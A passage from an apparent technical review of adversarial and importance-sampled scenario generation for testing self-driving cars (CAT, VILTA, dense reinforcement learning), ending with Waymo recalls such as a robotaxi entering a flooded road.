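The clearest safety gain came from adding vehicles, which reduced the cost by 41% compared with recorded traffic. The gain from TrafficGen's ordinary traffic is less certain, because the ranges overlap and each group had only five agents. Feng and colleagues didn't try making the recorded traffic denser by a simpler method, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a learned model.

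### Generating new attacks during training: CAT

A fixed set of hard scenarios becomes less useful as the agent learns to handle them. In *CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training), Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore generated new attacks throughout training, each aimed at how the agent was driving at that point. STRIVE is too slow for this. It took about 153 seconds per scene in their tests, so generating scenes for 10,000 training runs would take almost 18 days. CAT took 3.3 seconds per scene, or about nine hours for the same number.

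CAT saves this time by choosing among ready-made predictions instead of optimising a trajectory. For each training run it does the following:

1. A motion forecasting model proposes 32 trajectories for one other vehicle and gives each a probability.
2. CAT retrieves the last five paths that the agent took in the same scene.
3. It compares each proposed trajectory with each of those paths and records the time step k at which they first collide, if they do.
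4. It selects the trajectory with the highest score, and the agent practises against it.

The score of a trajectory is

P(trajectory) · Σ P(ego path) · 0.99ᵏ

where the sum covers only the ego paths that the trajectory would hit. The factor 0.99ᵏ reduces the value of later collisions, because predictions become less certain with time.

Suppose the five ego paths count equally and all collisions happen at step 40. A trajectory that has a probability of 10% and hits two of the five paths scores 0.10 · 0.4 · 0.67, or about 0.027. One that has a probability of 2% and hits all five scores about 0.013. CAT would select the first, which is less likely to cause a crash but much more likely to occur in real traffic.

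Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 400 Waymo scenes and tested them on 100 others.

| Attacks during training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, CAT's attacks | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Hand-written attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| CAT, generated once before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| CAT, generated during training | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

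The result on recorded traffic is the most convincing. The agent trained against new attacks crashed about a third less often than the agent trained without an adversary, and it completed almost as much of its route. Agents trained against hand-written attacks also crashed less often, but they made less progress, which suggests that they became too cautious.

The third column is weaker evidence because the test used the same kind of attack as the training. A fairer test would use attacks from another generator. Stoler and colleagues' later comparison was much less favourable to CAT. Their agents trained against it succeeded only slightly more often than those trained without an adversary.

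Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that 500 scenes can't cover every dangerous situation, and that their adversaries include no pedestrians or cyclists.

### A vision-language model as the adversary: VILTA

CAT can choose only from what its forecasting model proposes. *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, replaced that model with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. Several of the researchers worked at the carmaker Xiaomi.

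During training in the CARLA simulator, VILTA picks the nearest vehicle within a set distance of the ego vehicle. A fixed rule assigns that vehicle a dangerous manoeuvre based on its position. For example, a car ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, while one in the lane to the right cuts in.

Gemini does not draw the manoeuvre from scratch. It receives a simple predicted path and edits it to make it more dangerous. The starting path blends two others:

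point i = (1 − i/N) · (path at constant speed and turning rate) + (i/N) · (path along the lane)

where N is the number of points. The vehicle's current motion therefore determines the start of the path and the map determines its end. VILTA smooths the edited path, and a controller then drives the vehicle along it, which removes movements that a car could not make.

Chen and colleagues trained on one CARLA town and tested on three. They compared VILTA with CAT and with VLM-RL, an agent that learns from rewards computed by a vision-language model. The table gives averages over the three towns. In the hard tests, VILTA's own adversary attacked all the agents.

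| Agent | Crash rate, hard tests | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Collisions per km, ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 48% | 25% | 6.0 |
| CAT | 57% | 29% | 1.6 |
| VILTA | 34% | 21% | 4.8 |

VILTA did best in the hard tests, but it had trained against the adversary used in them. In ordinary traffic, VILTA had the lowest crash rate, but CAT had only a third as many collisions per kilometre as VILTA. Most of the difference in collisions per kilometre comes from one town, where the two agents crashed in the same share of runs.

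The samples are also small. The published averages and spreads are consistent with ten runs for each of three random seeds in each town, or 90 runs per agent. In ordinary traffic, VILTA would then have crashed 19 times, VLM-RL 23 times and CAT 26 times. These counts are too close to rank the agents.

Chen and colleagues also varied how often the agent met hard scenarios during training. With one hard scenario for every two ordinary ones, the setting in the main comparison, the agent crashed in 50% of the hard tests. With one for every four, eight or sixteen, it crashed in 27% to 30%. The best ratio will probably differ for other agents, so a developer should test several instead of assuming that more hard scenarios are better.

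Editing a path instead of having Gemini generate one from scratch made little difference to the trained agent, whose crash rate in the hard tests was 50% with editing and 53% without it. However, the edited paths brought the adversary closer to the ego vehicle.

### Why the share of crashes is not a crash rate

STRIVE made the rule-based planner crash in 27.4% of the scenes it attacked. This rate rises when the search improves or the planner gets worse, so it reflects both. It does not predict how often the planner would crash in similar scenes on the road, where other drivers would not be trying to hit it.

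A tester can recover a crash rate by weighting each run according to how likely it would have been in real traffic. This is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of a set of vehicle movements x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) its probability in the test. The weight is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimated crash rate over n runs is

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ), adding up only the runs that end in a crash.

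Suppose the driving system fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and each failure has a weight of 0.0001, meaning that the failing movements are 10,000 times as common in the test as in real traffic. The estimated failure rate in real traffic is then 200 · 0.0001 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 runs, compared with 20% in the test. With ordinary traffic, the tester would need about 10 million runs to see 200 failures.

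The estimate is correct on average only if q is greater than zero for every movement that could cause a crash in real traffic. If the generator cannot produce a driver who runs a red light, the estimate leaves out the crashes such drivers cause, however many tests are run.

Uneven weights also make the estimate unstable. In the example, one more failure with a weight of 0.02 would double it. If a test rarely produces the most common real crashes, its estimate can therefore stay reassuringly low for a long time and then rise abruptly.

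Most of the generators described so far don't provide what this calculation needs. CAT always picks the candidate with the highest score, so q is zero for all the others. STRIVE's search ends at a single solution and doesn't compute how probable that solution was. Even if q were known, the tester would need an accurate p for real traffic. A traffic model trained on recordings without crashes may be least accurate for the movements that lead to crashes.

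### Learning when to attack: dense reinforcement learning

Shuo Feng, Sun and colleagues designed a test around importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Shuo Feng, the lead author, is a different person from Lan Feng, who led the work on TrafficGen.

All the vehicles in their simulation normally choose manoeuvres with the same probabilities as human drivers. At certain moments, a neural network raises the probability that the vehicle most likely to cause a crash does something dangerous. The method records both the normal and the raised probability to compute the weight.

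For example, suppose a human driver would cut in at a given moment with probability 0.0001, and the network raises this to 0.1. If the vehicle cuts in, the weight of the run is multiplied by 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If it does anything else, the weight is multiplied by 0.9999 / 0.9, or about 1.11. The weight of the run is the product of these factors over all time steps. Because the network changes the probabilities at only a few moments, most of the factors are 1 and the product stays manageable.

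Ordinary reinforcement learning could not train such a network, because almost nothing dangerous happens in most time steps, so the few useful examples get lost. Shuo Feng and colleagues removed every time step that could not soon lead to a crash and joined the rest. This makes the useful information denser, which gives the method its name. In a simpler task of just causing crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

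The crash-rate test rewards the network for a precise estimate rather than a large number of crashes. The team showed why this matters by training another version on data from its own changing behaviour. That version caused more and more crashes during training but underestimated the crash rate in testing.

They checked the main version against a very long simulation of ordinary traffic, with a simulated autonomous vehicle driving 400 metres along a two-lane motorway in each run:

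| | Ordinary traffic | Dense reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the comparison | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Share of runs with a crash, before weighting | 0.0000158% | 0.321% |
| Runs needed for an estimate within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

After weighting, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the test, overall and for each type of crash. Without the weights, the crash rate was about 20,000 times too high.

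The 190 million runs follow from the same statistics as Kalra and Paddock's calculation for road tests. To estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, a tester needs to observe about (1.645 / 0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes, which takes about 190 million runs at the ordinary crash rate. Dense reinforcement learning reached the same precision with about 2,100 times fewer runs. It was roughly 2,400 times faster at a busy roundabout in Germany and about 940 times faster on simulated trips of 25 kilometres.

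The team then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware, on two tracks in Michigan. The car drove on the physical road while its software received simulated traffic as if it were real, so the virtual vehicles could attack without danger. The estimates reached the 30% margin after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each, too many to carry out, so the track results lack the direct check that supports the simulation results.

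These crash rates apply only to the traffic in the model. The tests varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather, road works or damaged signs. The estimates also depend on how accurately the model reproduces the rare manoeuvres of human drivers. If the modelled probability of a dangerous cut-in were wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated rate of crashes caused by such cut-ins would be wrong by the same factor.

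STRIVE is therefore more useful early in development, when a developer wants examples of what a planner does wrong. The weighted test from dense reinforcement learning is more useful later, when the developer has to decide whether the system is safe enough to release.

### Simulated scenarios as safety evidence

Developers and regulators now treat simulated scenarios as evidence of safety. The United Nations' 2026 rules for driverless vehicles require virtual tests as well as tests on tracks and roads.

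In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) claim that scenario-based simulation provides stronger evidence for regulators. Both work at the company General Autonomy and at New York University. Their method starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong and how serious it would be. A language model then turns each hazard into a program for the CARLA simulator. This lets a reviewer trace a test result back to the hazard it addresses, which is harder with a crash that an optimiser found. Chandra Shekar and Arab acknowledge that simulated tests can cover too few situations and lack realism.

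Their measure of coverage can make such evidence seem stronger than it is. They varied five quantities, including the speeds of the ego vehicle and of a pedestrian or cyclist, and divided each into five to nine ranges. They reported 100% coverage because their tests, just over 1,000 of them, included every range of every quantity at least once.

Nine well-chosen tests would have achieved the same score, since no quantity has more than nine ranges. The ranges form 7 · 5 · 8 · 9 · 6 = 15,120 combinations, so 1,000 tests can cover at most about 7% of them. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report testing 87% of the combinations they identified as critical. That figure is more informative, but it depends on how they chose those combinations. A regulator given a coverage figure should ask whether it refers to single values or combinations.

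### A recall that a search for collisions would have missed

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the road had a 40 mph speed limit, and Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration warned that entering a flooded road could cause a loss of control.

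IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports, from the regulator's letter, that the software recognised the hazard and slowed the vehicle but still let it drive into the water. The main problem was therefore apparently the decision about where to drive rather than the sensors. STRIVE tests this decision-making part of a driving system.

STRIVE would still have missed the robotaxi driving into the flood, because its search moves other vehicles towards the ego vehicle and no other vehicle was involved. Its maps don't include water, and its loss would not have changed when the robotaxi entered the flood, so a planner that drove into deep water without hitting another car would have passed the test.

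Waymo has since recalled vehicles for other faults of this kind. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents in which robotaxis drove onto closed motorways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed motorway lanes and others had not stayed stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

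Adversarial generators are better suited to other incidents, such as one in January 2026 when a Waymo vehicle hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car. According to Motor1, Waymo said the vehicle had braked from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact. ScenGE deliberately creates scenarios with hidden pedestrians like this one, and a tester could vary the child's speed and position to see when the vehicle can stop in time.

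A tester could also adapt a generator to find scenarios in which the vehicle drives into floodwater. Rempe and colleagues note that their search could target other failures, including driving onto non-drivable ground. The tester would mark a stretch of road as flooded, give the planner that information and count any entry as a failure. In CTG's rule language, the condition would be "always outside the flooded area", applied to the ego vehicle's path. But the search can test for flooding only if somebody has thought of it, so developers also need hazard analyses and reports from vehicles already on the road.
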